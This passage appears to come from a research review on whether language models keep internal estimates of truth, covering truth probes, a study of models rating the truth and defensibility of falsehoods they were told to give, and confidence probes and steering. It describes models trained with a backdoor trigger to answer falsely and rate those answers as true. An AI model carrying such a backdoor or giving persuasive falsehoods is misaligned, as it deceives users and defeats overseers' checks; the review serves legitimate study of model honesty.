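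Lampinen and colleagues favour a second reading, that the activations represent what the current speaker would hold true. This fits better with the argument between two language models. All the earlier arguments are still in the prompt when one side finishes and the other begins, so a single estimate of the truth should change only a little from one turn to the next, rather than swing to whichever side is speaking. But if truth probes measured the speaker's opinions, a prompt that made Llama answer as Darwin should have moved the probes' scores for Darwin's false beliefs much further towards true than it did.

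The probes may instead measure something else, such as plausibility or how well an answer fits the surrounding text. That would explain why scrambled premises moved the Llama 2 probes and why old scientific errors scored well above other falsehoods. It can't be the whole explanation for Gemma, since a probe that had broken down in a long conversation would have failed on general questions too. Contrast-Consistent Search did fail this way in many runs, with its directions falling from at least 90% accuracy on general questions before a conversation to below chance after it.

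The second reading best fits Gemma's reversals, and the third probably explains part of the Llama 2 results. The role-play study is the best evidence that a model can keep an estimate of truth when the prompt pushes it toward a different answer. It doesn't settle the herbal extract case, because a user who sincerely asserts a premise isn't asking the model to pretend.

A probe version of the crossed test would help separate these interpretations. A user asserts a false premise, and the researcher applies the probe to the same claim in the user's turn and in the model's turn. If the model's estimate of truth has changed, the probe's output should change in both turns. If the probe tracks who is speaking, its output should differ between the turns. If scrambled premises change the output just as much, the probe is responding to something other than evidence.

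### Asking about truth and defensibility separately

Researchers can also look for separate estimates by asking models two questions. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question, then rate how likely the answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. For the second rating, the researchers told the models to consider the answer's coherence and persuasiveness and disregard whether it was true. The models chose from ten categories, which the researchers converted to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95.

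In some runs, the prompt required a false answer. The table gives average ratings for truth and then for defensibility, for answers that a separate monitoring model judged deceptive on questions from the MASK benchmark.

| Instruction | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a falsehood plainly | 0.08 / 0.35 | 0.06 / 0.29 | 0.09 / 0.34 |
| Make the falsehood seem honest | 0.08 / 0.44 | 0.05 / 0.52 | 0.09 / 0.38 |
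| Also report the highest confidence you can justify | 0.06 / 0.70 | 0.05 / 0.67 | 0.11 / 0.59 |

Pressure to sound certain roughly doubled the defensibility ratings but left the truth ratings close to the minimum. A model that could only rate how well an answer held together would have given similar ratings for both. People who compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher defensibility rating.

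A model told to lie could rate its answer as unlikely to be true simply because it is following the instruction. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed the same model the question and its answer again in a fresh context, without the instruction or the earlier ratings. On one set of ethical scenarios, Qwen and GPT-OSS still rated the falsehoods they had been told to give at about 0.05. On MASK and another benchmark, the ratings usually rose without the instruction, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

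When prompts put the model under pressure without asking for a falsehood, Qwen and GLM answers that the monitor judged deceptive got fresh-context truth ratings between 0.16 and 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for other answers. Within the original context, Qwen's truth rating distinguished deceptive answers from the others with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 on the two benchmarks, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for its defensibility rating. This may partly reflect ordinary error detection, because the monitor could see the reference answers and rarely flagged a correct reply, so most of the answers it flagged were wrong.

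Training can remove the difference. The researchers tested models trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained a trigger, such as a woman's name. When the trigger was present, versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-72B rated their false answers at 0.84 and 0.87 for truth. Asking the models whether those answers were true would not have exposed them, because the training had changed the ratings along with the answers.

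None of these experiments gave the model a user's premises, but the same method could be used with them. For the herbal extract, a researcher could ask for both ratings after the user's message, then ask about the extract again in a fresh context without the message. If the truth rating was 0.95 with the message and 0.14 without it, the model still has access to its earlier estimate. The comparison can't show that 0.14 is the right answer, because the fresh context also removes any evidence the message provided.

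### Internal signals of accuracy

A model's activations can also predict whether its answer will be right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had three models with seven or eight billion parameters answer each question 50 times. They then trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share.

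A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes pointed in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but fails to report it.

The angle is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because two probes can be at right angles and still always give the same result. This happens, for example, if each probe reads one of two numbers in the activations that are always equal. The calibration errors are better evidence of a gap. On mathematics problems, the expected calibration error of stated confidence was 0.149 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.351 for Mistral 7B and 0.360 for Qwen2.5-7B.

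To close the gap, they used *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it writes. They built the vector by taking the average activations when the model stated high confidence in a question and subtracting the average when it stated low confidence in the same question. Stated confidence rose when they added more of the vector and fell when they subtracted it. For each new question, they used the accuracy probe to set a target, then added as much of the vector as it usually took to reach that target. The calibration errors fell to 0.037, 0.033 and 0.107.

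The steering target comes from the probe, so steering adds no knowledge here. A developer who only needs a calibrated number could show the user the probe's estimate and skip the 50 steered samples that the method averages for each question.

Miao and Ungar found that when the prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They call this contamination by reasoning. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, so the directions were already opposed before the model had written any reasoning.

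Stated confidence does help to predict a model's behavior, however. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. Token-probability confidence and stated confidence from the first round both helped to predict which questions a model would decline in the second, although stated confidence was worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that both measures imperfectly reflect a richer internal signal.

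Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. They built the steering vector from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining, so the steering acted partly on declining itself. That makes the size of the effect less surprising, though they attributed about two thirds of it to confidence moving from declining to the real answers.

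Neither steering study put a false premise in the prompt. If a misleading document raised the model's stated confidence but lowered the accuracy probe's estimate, the probe could warn the user. If the document raised both, steering one to match the other would make them more consistent without correcting the mistake.
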